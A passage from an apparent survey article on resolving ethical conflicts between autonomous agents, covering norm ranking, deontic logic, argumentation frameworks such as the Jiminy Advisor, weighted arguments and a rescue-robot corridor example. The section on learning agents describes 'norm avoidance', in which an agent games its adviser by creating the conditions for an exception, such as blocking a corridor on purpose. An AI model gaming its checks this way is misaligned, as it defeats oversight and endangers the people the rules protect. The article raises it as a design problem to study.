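# Methods for resolving ethical dilemmas among interacting autonomous agents

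## What makes a dilemma among several agents different

Autonomous agents are robots, vehicles and computer programs that perceive their surroundings and choose actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include driverless cars and programs that book meetings for their users. When several agents act in the same place, each one's actions change what the others can do, and their rules, goals or users' values sometimes require incompatible actions. If people could be hurt whichever action is taken, a person or a system must decide which demand takes priority. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many methods for doing this, including ranking the rules in advance, having the agents calculate outcomes, letting them bargain, vote or argue, and referring the question to a human.

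### The basic terms

Definitions of an agent differ in detail, but nearly all of them center on autonomy, which is more than automation. In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference by contrasting a washing machine, which always performs the same actions in the same order, with a scouting robot, which has to adapt to unpredictable terrain. They add that a human operator supervises every autonomous system at some level, so autonomy describes the machine's relationship with people as much as the machine itself.

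A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes each agent as pursuing its own goals while coordinating with the others towards the system's goals. An agent controls only its own actions. A self-driving car, for example, sets its own speed and steering but can only anticipate what the pedestrian or the car in the next lane will do.

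A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. Norms can conflict even when each seems harmless on its own. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, imagines a shop worker, Andy, who must answer the phone at once when a customer calls and must also serve customers at the till between ten and eleven. If the phone rings while he has a customer at the till, he will break one of the rules. Agents can break norms, unlike physical constraints. A red light forbids a car to go on but does not stop it as a concrete barrier would. Sifakis stresses that a norm still applies after an agent has decided to break it.

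Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, for one party or for all. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. For example, an action with an even chance of yielding a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. An agent uses norms to determine which actions are open to it and utilities to compare those actions.

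An ethical dilemma, in the broad sense that suits engineering, is a situation in which every available choice gives up something that morally matters. Philosophers often use a stricter definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon fails the last condition. A man has promised to return a weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind, and preventing harm clearly outweighs keeping the promise. The stricter definition is important in moral theory but matters less to someone building a robot, because the robot has to act whether or not the conflict meets it.

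### Two agents, each with a duty

Andy holds both of his conflicting duties himself. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) distinguished such cases from those in which one agent ought to do A and another ought to do B, and each can do its own part, but A and B cannot both happen. In his example, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a particular doll for her birthday tomorrow. The only shop in town that sells it has one left, and neither parent knows about the other. Both follow act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected. Each parent correctly concludes, from what can be foreseen, that buying the doll is right.

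McConnell says that a theory has internal harmony if it never gives one agent incompatible orders, and social harmony if it never brings agents into conflict with each other. The parents' theory in this story gives each of them one clear instruction but still brings them into conflict, even though nobody has reasoned badly. The same can happen to machines. A robot tested alone could reach a single verdict in every trial, then deadlock with an identical copy of itself.

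McConnell argues that when two agents cannot both fulfil their duties, it matters which one does. One duty can weigh far more than the other, and even when the duties are equal, choosing who fulfils theirs is a moral choice. But there may be nobody in a position to make that choice. A single agent can choose between its own two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view on which a combined act by two agents can be chosen only where there is a central standpoint from which to deliberate, such as a company or a nation may have. Two agents that happen to meet have no such standpoint, and the methods for resolving their conflicts in effect supply one.

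McConnell doubts that knowing of the conflict would help the parents, because neither could agree to sacrifice their own integrity to preserve the other's, unless both cared only about results. Robots have no integrity to protect, so the objection seems weaker for them, but it still applies to the people they work for. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) treat an agent as the helper of a principal, a person or organisation that makes decisions in the system. They use the wider term stakeholder for anyone with an interest in how the system works. When a hospital patient is transferred, the nurse and the physician are principals, while the patient is generally a stakeholder with no part in the decision. A robot that gives way therefore does so on behalf of someone, often at the expense of someone else who has no say.

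McConnell limits his term to conflicts within a single moral theory, so it excludes the case of two enemy soldiers who are each obliged by their own side to kill the other. Conflicts between machines that belong to different organisations will often fall outside the term for the same reason. These conflicts are harder to resolve in practice because the machines may have no common theory to appeal to.

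### Where the conflicts arise

Belloni and colleagues wrote as the team of ETHICAA, a project on ethics and autonomous agents that the French National Research Agency funded for 55 months from January 2014. They locate ethical conflict in four places:

- inside one agent, when its own ethical rules are inconsistent;
- between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, as when one user's welfare pulls against the common welfare;
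- between an agent and its human operator or user, who disagree about a decision;
- between several agents, humans included, whose goals clash.

One incident can fall into several categories at once. Murukannaiah and colleagues instead sort conflicts by whether they are between two norms, between a norm and a user's values, or between the values of two users.

The ETHICAA team worked from four invented cases. "The conflicting Unmanned Air Vehicle" is about a drone in conflict with its operator, "The lying personal assistant" is about a scheduling program that has to keep a secret, and "The benevolent monitoring agent" is about a medical program whose patient wants privacy. The fourth case, "The responsible vehicle", has no human in command.

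In one example, software is driving a car along a two-lane road, with several vehicles coming the other way in the neighbouring lane. A faulty car suddenly heads straight for it. The software can stay in its lane and collide with the faulty car, or change lanes to avoid it and risk an accident there. No central controller directs the traffic, and each vehicle's program decides based on its own assessment of the situation. The natural approach is to estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be in each lane, then take the lane with the lower expected harm.

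Belloni and colleagues see two obstacles. First, the software's model of the road may be too incomplete to tell the options apart, or their total expected harm may be equal. Second, the total leaves out responsibility, which would be a problem even with perfect information. If the car stays in its lane, the faulty vehicle causes the crash, and neither the software nor its users are responsible. If it changes lanes, it may cause a crash itself. Two options with the same expected harm can therefore differ morally. The team asks how to bring responsibility into the decision but does not answer. A designer could add a penalty for causing a crash, but someone would then have to decide how many more injuries the car should accept to avoid causing one, and a carmaker has an obvious interest in setting that number high.

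All four cases involve at least one human who stands to lose control over something important, several agents without central control, and a question of who is responsible. The team suggests that an agent could delay the decision, hand it to another agent, give up a goal, or look for new data that might remove the conflict. When a car is coming head-on, there is no time for most of these options. The cases describe requirements for a future system and do not test one. ETHICAA's later report, *Building ethical collectives*, extends the work to groups of agents.

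### Facing a dilemma and being to blame

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) gives an exact definition of a dilemma. It models a situation as a game in which each agent picks an action and the combination of actions determines what can happen next. An agent, or a coalition of agents choosing together, faces a dilemma between several statements when it has to choose knowingly which of them will be true. The paper writes this as [C: φ₁, …, φₙ], where C is the coalition and each φ is a statement such as "Alice dies". Every choice open to C must guarantee some particular statement on the list, no matter how the other agents act. No shorter list may meet that condition, which keeps out irrelevant alternatives.

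Two small diagrams show what the definition adds. In the first, an agent can choose left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. The second adds a neutral action, after which either Alice or Bob dies and the agent cannot control which.

Suppose that Alice dies. On a common philosophical account, an agent is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it. In both diagrams, the agent is to blame for Alice's death, because going right would have saved her. The agent is not to blame for the fact that one of the two is dead, because no action could have prevented that. This account of blame therefore does not distinguish the two situations.

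The two diagrams differ in the choice the agent faces. With only left and right available, it must knowingly select a victim. When a neutral action is also available, that action guarantees neither "Alice dies" nor "Bob dies", so the condition on guarantees fails and there is no dilemma. Naumov and Yew prove that no formula built from ordinary logic and blame (who could have prevented what) can distinguish the two diagrams, while a formula about dilemmas can.

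Naumov and Yew's definition doesn't require the statements to be bad, so a forced choice between tea and coffee would qualify. Whether a dilemma is ethical depends on which statements the modeller lists. The definition also excludes cases where chance decides the outcome or where the agent doesn't know what its actions will do. An agent that cannot tell which of its actions kills Alice and which kills Bob therefore faces no dilemma. This fits their concern with conscious choice, but it has the awkward result that engineers could rid a robot of dilemmas by leaving out a sensor. Letting chance pick the victim is also a decision, which the designer would have to defend.

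The definition is most useful when there are several agents. In Naumov and Yew's traffic example, four pedestrians are stuck on a four-lane highway, and two self-driving cars, a and b, are too close to stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. If car a pulls right, its own passengers and some of those in the bus it hits will die. If it does not, either the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or car b hits the other bus. Car a cannot choose among these three outcomes alone because they also depend on car b. If the cars decide jointly, they can choose who dies: the pedestrians, the people in both cars, or the people in one car and some of those in the bus it hits. Cooperation gives the cars more control but also makes the choice harder, because neither can now attribute the result to the other.

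One car's rules also change the other's dilemma. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager said that the company's self-driving cars should give first priority to saving the people inside, a policy the company later retracted. If car a follows such a policy, it never pulls into the bus. Car b then has one fewer possible outcome, even though car b's program is the same.

### The corridor example

Methods are easier to compare on a single case with fixed numbers. The following case is invented, including its figures.

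A building is on fire and has one usable corridor. Two rescue robots need it, and whichever goes second must wait. Robot A is carrying one badly hurt patient. Robot B is on its way to three trapped people. The order decides everyone's chances of survival:

| Order | The patient with robot A | Each of the three people robot B is going to |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B goes first | 0.2 | 0.6 |

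A hospital runs robot A and a fire service runs robot B, and the two organisations have different rules because they have different duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general obligations, which everyone has, from role-related ones, such as a lifeguard's duty to swimmers in distress. A hospital has a role-related duty to a patient already in its care, and a fire service has one to people trapped by a fire. Neither general nor role-related obligations always outrank the other kind, and in this case the conflict is between two role-related duties.

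We assume for now that both robots have all the figures. The ETHICAA team would then classify this as a conflict between agents, though the underlying conflict is between two organisations and four people, none of whom gets a say. In Naumov and Yew's terms, the two robots, acting as a coalition, must knowingly choose one row of the table. Neither can settle the order alone, because one robot must go while the other waits.

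### The families of methods

Most research on machine ethics concerns a single agent, as does most of the survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*. Two of the families of methods they describe also apply to groups. Rule-based methods give the agents norms to follow and a way to rank those norms when they conflict. Utility-based methods predict the outcome of each option and choose the one with the highest utility. Designers can also combine the two by using rules to limit what an agent may do in pursuit of the best outcome, as *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) does for simulated search and rescue.

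Three further methods need more than one participant. In negotiation, the agents exchange offers, and each accepts or rejects them by its own standard. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists getting negotiations to converge without crossing fixed ethical limits as an open challenge. In voting, each participant ranks the options, and an aggregation rule turns the rankings into one decision. In deliberation, the agents exchange reasons and may change their judgements before deciding. The agents can also refer the matter to a human. Whichever method the designers choose, they need a fallback rule in case it produces no decision in time.

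## Rules, priorities among rules, and arguments between rule systems

A rule-based agent first collects the duties from every norm whose conditions match the facts it has observed. It then checks whether it can carry out all of these duties together. If it cannot, a priority rule determines which norm takes precedence. People write the norms and priorities in advance, so they make most of the moral decisions before the agent runs.

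### Matching norms to facts and ranking them

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) divides norms into three kinds. A regulative norm imposes a duty, such as the duty of a device that collects data about its users to protect their privacy. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what, for example that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A permissive norm makes an exception to a duty, for example by allowing a professional to break a client's confidence when the client is a threat to others. The agent first applies the constitutive norms repeatedly until no new facts follow, then applies the other two kinds to the enlarged set of facts. It never treats a duty as a fact, because a company that ought to register in Norway may not have done so.

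Some rules conflict as written, while others conflict only in particular circumstances. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) gives an example of each. "Thou shalt not kill" conflicts with a rule that permits killing in self-defence, but a designer can settle this by stating when the exception applies. The second conflict is harder to settle. One missile is heading for a hospital and another for a military building, and a drone can intercept only one of them. One rule tells the drone to protect lives, and another tells it to protect the country's defences.

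The corridor case is like the drone case. "Worst hurt first" and "larger group first" lead to the same choice whenever the worst-hurt person belongs to the larger group, so the hospital and the fire service could use their rules for years without noticing a problem.

Lawyers have long used three tests to rank conflicting rules, and designers of rule-based agents have borrowed them. A rule from a higher authority takes priority over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a more specific rule over a more general one. All three work best inside a single legal order. In the corridor, neither organisation has authority over the other, neither rule is a special case of the other, and it would be odd to let four people's chances depend on which organisation updated its manual last. Liao and colleagues compare such stakeholders to sovereign countries, which international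 law does not rank.

Designers can rank moral principles instead of rules. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Dennis and colleagues for aircraft whose air navigation rules conflict. The system ranks four principles and picks the action that violates them least: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. This works well when a pilotless aircraft has to choose between a field of cows and a shed, but it doesn't resolve the corridor case, where the top principle counts against both options.

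### Why the logic of obligation breaks down

A designer might hope to avoid ranking norms by writing them in a formal logic and letting the agent deduce what to do. The obvious candidate is standard deontic logic, which adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where Op means that p ought to be the case. One of its axioms is ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), which means that p and not-p cannot both be obligatory.

Let p stand for "robot A goes first". One of the robots has to go first, so "robot B goes first" means ¬p. The hospital's rule gives Op and the fire service's rule gives O¬p. Together they contradict the axiom, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

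Dropping the axiom alone does not help. The logic still makes every logical truth obligatory, and Oq still follows from O(p → q) and Op. For any statement q, p → (¬p → q) is a logical truth, so it is obligatory. Combining it with Op gives O(¬p → q), and combining that with O¬p gives Oq. Since q can be any statement, a single conflict between two rules would oblige the robots to do everything, including rescuing everybody and rescuing nobody, which makes the whole rulebook useless.

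Contradictions have also caused problems in working systems. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys rule-based governors, modules that approve or block an agent's plans. The builders of the first governors used formal logic and found that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave.

Many later logics permit conflicting obligations. Liao and colleagues instead treat norms as rules for drawing conclusions, which an agent may decline to apply. The agent looks for the largest sets of norms it can apply together without contradiction. They call the conclusions from each such set an extension. If there is one extension, the agent has its answer. If there are two and they contain opposite duties, the agent faces a dilemma, but the conflict does not affect the duties they share. In the corridor, one extension sends robot A first and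 the other sends robot B first, but both include a duty not to run over people in the doorway. The agent can identify exactly which duties conflict, but it still has no way to choose between them.

### Judging one's own options and other agents' conduct

In 2016 Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, members of the ETHICAA project, published a judgement process for agents that have several ethical principles. The process depends on a distinction between morals and ethics, which *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains. Morals label actions as good or bad in a given context. Ethics reconciles those labels with the law and with the agent's desires and abilities, to find an option that is right or at least acceptable. For example, stealing is bad, but it may still be acceptable for a starving orphan to take an apple from a supermarket.

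The agent first works out which actions are possible and which are moral. It then uses each of its ethical principles to classify every action as ethical or not. Often no action satisfies all the principles, so the agent also has a ranking of them. In the last stage, as Chaput and colleagues describe it, the agent discards the actions that fail its most preferred principle. If several actions remain, it applies the next principle, and so on until one action is left.

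Suppose that robot A ranks "never abandon a patient in your care" above "help as many people as you can", and that robot B ranks the same two principles in the reverse order. Robot A can enter the corridor or wait. Its first principle eliminates waiting, so it enters without applying the second. Robot B's first principle also eliminates waiting. Both robots enter and block each other.

The ranking also does not account for how large a harm is, because each principle gives only a yes or a no. Waiting cuts the patient's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.2, but robot A would still refuse to wait if the chance fell only to 0.89.

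An agent can use the same process, with its own values and principles, to judge whether another agent's action was ethical. Chaput and colleagues mention a long-term aim of turning such judgements into a measure of trust. In the corridor, each robot would judge the other's conduct unethical, and they might trust each other less next time. Boissier and colleagues also want an agent to represent another agent's ethics and check whether that agent follows them. This seems more useful, because if robot A can see that robot B is following the fire service's declared principles, it can tell a disagreement over principles from a malfunction. Neither kind of judgement would clear the corridor, because judging an agent doesn't give anyone the power to overrule it.

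Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, object that the model does not explain why an action counts as right, fair or moral, and that it ignores causality and the effects of actions on the world. The objection is serious because, if a programmer enters "leaving a patient: immoral", the agent is only looking up the programmer's judgement.

Their own model fills part of the gap by representing events and their effects. But for duty-based ethics, they too rely on a function that labels each decision good, neutral, bad or undetermined, and they don't specify how it works. They note that denouncing a criminal and denouncing someone in 1945 are likely to get different labels. A rule-based method can rank, combine and apply moral labels, but somebody has to supply them. When several organisations are involved, the designers also have to decide whose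 labels the agent should use.

### The Jiminy Advisor

The Jiminy Advisor, which Liao and colleagues named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, is a design for an agent that uses norms submitted by each of its stakeholders, such as the manufacturer, the legal system and the user. The stakeholders don't have to reveal the moral theories behind their norms or agree on one. Software representatives of the stakeholders form a "moral council" inside the agent, and the advisor looks for a recommendation that survives the arguments between them.

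An argument here is a chain of norms that leads from observed facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is incompatible with the other's conclusion or with a step the other depends on. The attack defeats the other argument unless the attacked step has higher priority. Observed facts have priority over duties. Permissions do too, because they encode exceptions. Two duties have equal priority by default, so when each is incompatible with the other, they defeat each other.

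The advisor then needs a standard for deciding which arguments stand, which logicians call an argumentation semantics. The usual standards go back to work by Dung in 1995. A set of arguments defends an argument if it defeats everything that defeats that argument. A set is a complete extension if no member defeats another, it defends all its members, and it includes every argument it defends. Two kinds of complete extension are important here:

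- The grounded extension is the smallest one. To build it, start with the arguments that nothing defeats, discard whatever they defeat, add any arguments that this rescues, and repeat until nothing changes. There is always exactly one, but it can be empty.
- A preferred extension is one that cannot be made any larger. There is always at least one, and there may be several that disagree.

The grounded extension suits a cautious designer because it contains only arguments that nobody can successfully dispute. Preferred extensions represent the different positions someone could consistently hold. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions in their main example because the grounded one can easily leave the agent with no recommendation.

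That example is a smart speaker in Norway that has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. The law requires the manufacturer's devices to obey the law, and requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user wants the speaker to protect privacy but also to report serious threats. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without explicit permission when it detects such a danger, and contributes the constitutive norm about companies registered in Norway. The advisor works through up to four levels:

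1. It considers each stakeholder separately. The user's two norms clash, and the privacy argument defeats the reporting argument. The three stakeholders end up recommending three incompatible things.
2. It puts all the arguments together. Two preferred extensions remain. In one, the speaker collects data and reports the threat, and in the other it protects privacy.
3. It puts all the norms together, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR now produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR. This makes matters worse, because there are now three preferred extensions.
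4. It applies its own norms about which stakeholder takes precedence in which circumstances. When the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. When there is a grave danger, the law outranks the user. One extension survives: obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

The result sacrifices the user's privacy while requiring compliance with a privacy law, because the advisor has no information about the content of the GDPR. It uses only labels and a list of which labels are incompatible, so the people who write that list have a large influence on the outcome.

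The third level can also help resolve the dilemma. In a variant of the example, a legal permission not to protect privacy replaces the GDPR norm. The permission applies only to companies doing business in Norway, and the manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business there. Together, the permission and the manufacturer's norm defeat the user's privacy argument, which resolves the dilemma without ranking the stakeholders.

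### The corridor as a set of arguments

The corridor example starts with two arguments that defeat each other. The hospital argues that robot A should go first because the patient is the worst hurt, while the fire service argues that robot B should go first because three people are more than one.

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and a cautious agent gets no advice. There are two preferred extensions, one for each argument. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so both positions are consistent and neither is better supported. The survival chances don't affect this result, which would be the same if each of the three trapped people had a 0.59 chance of survival instead of 0.3 when robot A went first.

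Now suppose a sensor shows that the corridor is too narrow for a stretcher, and robot A is carrying its patient on one. This fact defeats "worst hurt first" because robot A cannot get through the corridor, and a duty cannot defeat a fact in return. "Larger group first" then has no undefeated attacker. The grounded extension, which is also the only preferred extension, now contains the stretcher argument and "larger group first", so robot B goes first.

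| Arguments in play | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| "Worst hurt first" and "larger group first" | Empty | Two: one for each argument |
| The same, plus "the corridor cannot take a stretcher" | The stretcher argument and "larger group first" | The same single set |
| The same, plus a second sensor reading that the corridor is wide enough | Empty | Three: two send robot B first, one sends robot A first |

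The hospital can accept this result more easily than a ruling that its patient matters less, because it rests on a measurement, not a ranking of the two organisations. But the measurement also changes the case, because the patient's 0.2 chance depended on robot A following robot B through the corridor. If a stretcher cannot pass, robot A needs another way to move the patient, and somebody has to recalculate the figures.

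The last row of the table shows that the dilemma returns if another sensor contradicts the first and nothing favours either reading. Robot B goes first in two of the three preferred extensions, but that majority is not a reason to send B first, because the number of extensions depends on how the arguments are connected. The 2023 version of the Jiminy Advisor avoids conflicting readings by assuming that all stakeholders start from the same consistent set of observations, which two robots in a burning building may not have.

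The advisor is also part of a single agent. To use it in the corridor, the hospital and the fire service would have to install the same advisor in both robots, with the same norms and facts, or have the robots consult a shared one. If the sensor reading never came, the two organisations would need a norm for the fourth level, such as "in a fire, the fire service's norms take precedence". Liao and colleagues assume that such norms are given, but getting two organisations to agree on one could well be harder than building the robots.

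### Speed, predictability and explanation

A computer can apply a small set of rules quickly, and three arguments about a corridor would take it almost no time. Larger systems can be much slower because each level of the Jiminy Advisor can increase the number of candidate extensions exponentially. For self-driving vehicles, Liao and colleagues propose that the advisor start at the first level, move up while time remains, and return its best recommendation at the deadline. They expect higher levels to give better advice in general, but the smart speaker example shows why this is not reliable. An advisor interrupted after the third level would have had more unresolved options than after the second.

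The main advantage of rules is probably predictability. The same norms, priorities and facts always produce the same extensions. If they produce only one, two robots with the same information will agree on who goes first without exchanging another message. Engineers can also check a rule-based system before they deploy it. Nallur reports that Dennis and colleagues did this for their autonomous aircraft with model checking, which examines a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. They verified that any plan the aircraft selected would violate no ethical concerns, or as few as possible, but only in the context they modelled.

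The advisor can explain a conclusion with little extra work by retracing its steps. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and the set of arguments contains the reasons for both. The patient's family could learn that robot B went first because three people were waiting for it, and that the opposing rule, which favoured the patient, failed because the stretcher did not fit. The family might reject these reasons, but they would know which one to challenge. Such an explanation shows how the conclusion follows from the rules, but gives no reason to think that the rules are good.

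The evidence for these advantages is mostly theoretical. Liao and colleagues supported their design with proofs and worked examples but did not test it on a device or with real stakeholders.

### Unforeseen cases, disputed priorities and late submissions

Stakeholders have to predict morally sensitive situations before they can write norms for them. The Jiminy Advisor first checks whether the facts match the conditions of any norm that imposes a duty or defines a relevant fact. If none match, the agent carries on with its ordinary program. This saves time, but the system does not treat a danger as a moral problem if nobody anticipated it. If neither organisation had imagined two robots meeting in a corridor, both robots would drive in. Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate, and doubts that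 rules fixed in advance can achieve this.

Fixed rules can also become outdated. Chaput and colleagues point out that what a society considers ethical can change during a machine's working life, and that only one of the ten approaches in Nallur's survey could keep learning. Liao and colleagues reply that the law has the same limits, and that people can amend an advisor's norms as they amend statutes. That is reasonable for a smart speaker, but less reassuring in medical care, where a gap in the norms could harm a patient before anyone amends them.

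Technical details can obscure disputes about priorities. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the advisor, ranks values instead of stakeholders. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. Under one preferred extension, the house should call the police, and under the other it should not. The ranking puts legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health.

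Each extension promotes several values, so the house also needs a way to compare sets of values. Under one standard method, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The extension in which the house calls the police then ranks higher, because it includes legality. Under a second standard method, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. The two extensions then tie, because both include health, the lowest value. Even if the family, the manufacturer and the legal system agreed on the whole ranking, a programmer's choice between these methods could decide whether the house calls the police.

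The 2023 version replaces the single ranking with norms that depend on the circumstances. This shifts the dispute to which circumstances apply. If the law takes precedence in life-threatening situations, each stakeholder has a reason to argue about what counts as life-threatening. Liao and colleagues include a safeguard that stops a stakeholder from triggering a priority in its own favour merely by asserting a contested classification.

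Another weakness is that the order in which the parties submit their norms can affect the outcome. In the 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues observe that if the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, and the user writes norms after seeing theirs, the user may gain an unfair advantage. The traditional priority tests make this worse. Suppose the hospital files "worst hurt first" and the fire service reads it before replying. The fire service can file "larger group first, even if someone outside the group is worse hurt". That rule is both later and more specific, so it wins on two of the three tests, although the fire service has given no new reason for it. The organisations could remove the advantage of going last by submitting their norms at the same time, without seeing each other's. Liao and colleagues suggest looking to voting theory for ways to treat stakeholders fairly.

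### Weighted arguments

Plain argumentation often ends in a tie because it treats every successful attack alike. Baldi and colleagues add weights. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. Respect for the patient's autonomy supports leaving the medicine, and the duty to do good supports giving it. Without weights, there are two solutions, one for each principle.

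The weights describe the situation and do not rank the principles. The risk of physical harm gets a 7 and the patient's reluctance gets a 9. An argument takes its weight from the facts it uses, and an attack takes its weight from the attacking argument. The user also sets an "inconsistency budget", the amount of conflict they will tolerate, and the program may ignore attacks whose weight is within the budget. A budget of zero leaves the two original solutions, while a budget of 7 adds a third that keeps both principles. This third solution supports giving the medicine with a weight of 7 and not giving it with a weight of 9, so the program weakly recommends respecting the refusal. A human operator can override this recommendation.

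The robot cannot carry out the third solution, since it cannot both give and withhold the medicine, but the operator can use the solution to see how strong each side is. Baldi and colleagues intend this use, because they want the system to disentangle ethical conflicts and leave people to resolve them.

It is less clear whether the method avoids ranking the principles. A 7 for risk and a 9 for reluctance are comparable only if a point counts equally on both scales, and deciding that it does is a moral judgement. A slightly higher risk score would change the advice. In the corridor, someone would have to put the severity of one person's injuries and the number of people trapped on the same scale, and the choice of scale would determine who went first. The weights break ties, but choosing them still means deciding the disputed priority. Baldi and colleagues provide a working program and this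 example, but have not yet tried the method on real cases.

### Finding conflicts before they happen

In traffic research, *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that developers find conflicts while they are designing a vehicle, so that it has fewer to resolve on the road. In one of its examples, which resembles the corridor, two vehicles reach a narrowing road at the same moment, and each aims to proceed without a collision.

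They define a conflict as a situation in which an agent, given its beliefs, has no strategy that clearly serves its goals better than the others. Developers can therefore change the agent's beliefs, its available strategies or its goals, and any one of these changes may be enough. For example, if a car overtakes cyclists closely enough to frighten them but cannot detect their discomfort, its developers can improve its beliefs by teaching it to recognise the signs, restrict its behaviour by disabling close overtaking, or relax its goal of a short journey. Similarly, developers could give the rescue robots a map that shows the width of the corridor, fit robot A with a narrower stretcher, or get the two organisations to agree on an order before there is a fire.

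To find such cases, developers start with rough assumptions about what stakeholders value, simulate typical encounters and look for conflicts. They then show the conflicts to the stakeholders and revise the model. Simulating a rulebook tests it better than reading it does, because simulation can reveal rules that clash only in particular circumstances.

For the conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues propose setting explicit limits on when a vehicle may choose between values. In their example, a car on a motorway may start trading off lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has agreed that the journey may take up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over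 control. It also prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives in time.

The method may be most useful when the stakes are low, as in this example. Rakow and colleagues accept that machines may not be allowed to settle more contested conflicts on their own. They present a concept without experiments and leave open what it would mean for a vehicle to uphold a value. One suggestion is to count how often the value prevails, for instance by requiring environmental concerns to take priority over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. However, a car could satisfy that rule and still ignore environmental concerns whenever they mattered most.

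### Learning agents under rule-based advisers

A third line of work combines argument with learning. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues that designs like the Jiminy Advisor often struggle in large and uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and some rule will be broken whatever the agent does. His system combines such an adviser with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The adviser determines which norms apply and whether the agent has violated them, and the agent learns to do its task while complying. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that automatically extracts the reasons for and against applying a norm, because writing them all by hand takes too much work.

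This combination creates a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to game the norms. This is possible because arguments allow exceptions, and an agent may be able to create the conditions for one. Suppose robot B earned a reward for reaching its three people quickly, and had learned that "worst hurt first" does not apply when a stretcher cannot get through. It could push debris into the corridor. The stretcher argument would then be true, robot B would go first, and the adviser would find no violation. A designer who writes exceptions into a rulebook therefore has to check whether the agent that benefits from an exception can also cause it. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce such behaviour in learning agents.

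## Choosing by predicted outcomes

An agent that chooses by predicted outcomes takes the size of each harm into account, unlike one that follows ranked rules. It estimates how each course of action would affect everyone, turns the estimates into numbers and picks the action with the best result. Consequentialism is the philosophical view that only consequences make an act right. Act utilitarianism, which put the two parents in conflict over the last doll, is one version of it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who built some of the first robots of this kind, gives an engineer's reason for starting with consequentialism in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. A simulation can estimate consequences, and he finds it much harder to think how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue.

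### From joint actions to a choice

Agents that share a model of the situation can reach a decision in five steps:

1. List the joint actions. A joint action consists of one action for each agent. Each rescue robot can enter the corridor or wait, so there are four: A enters and B waits, B enters and A waits, both enter, or both wait.
2. Predict the possible outcomes of each joint action and their probabilities.
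3. Give each outcome a utility for each person it affects.
4. Combine the utilities across people into one score for each joint action.
5. Choose the joint action with the highest score, and have each agent do its part.

The list of joint actions in the first step grows very fast as agents are added. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions, and two hundred such agents have too many to list. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) simulated agents fishing in a shared lake. One of the learning methods they tested scores every joint action, so they could run it with only five agents. Two robots at a corridor have only two orders of passing to compare, if we assume that blocking the corridor or leaving it empty is worse for everybody.

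The third step already involves moral decisions. The simplest choice for the corridor is to assign a utility of 1 to a person who survives and 0 to a person who dies, which makes each person's expected utility equal to their chance of survival. This choice also gives every life equal weight and ignores pain, lasting injury and damage to the robots.

For the fourth step, let x be a joint action, P(o | x) the probability that x leads to outcome o, and uᵢ(o) the utility of that outcome for person i. The expected utility of x for person i is

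EUᵢ(x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · uᵢ(o)

There are three common ways to combine these numbers for n people:

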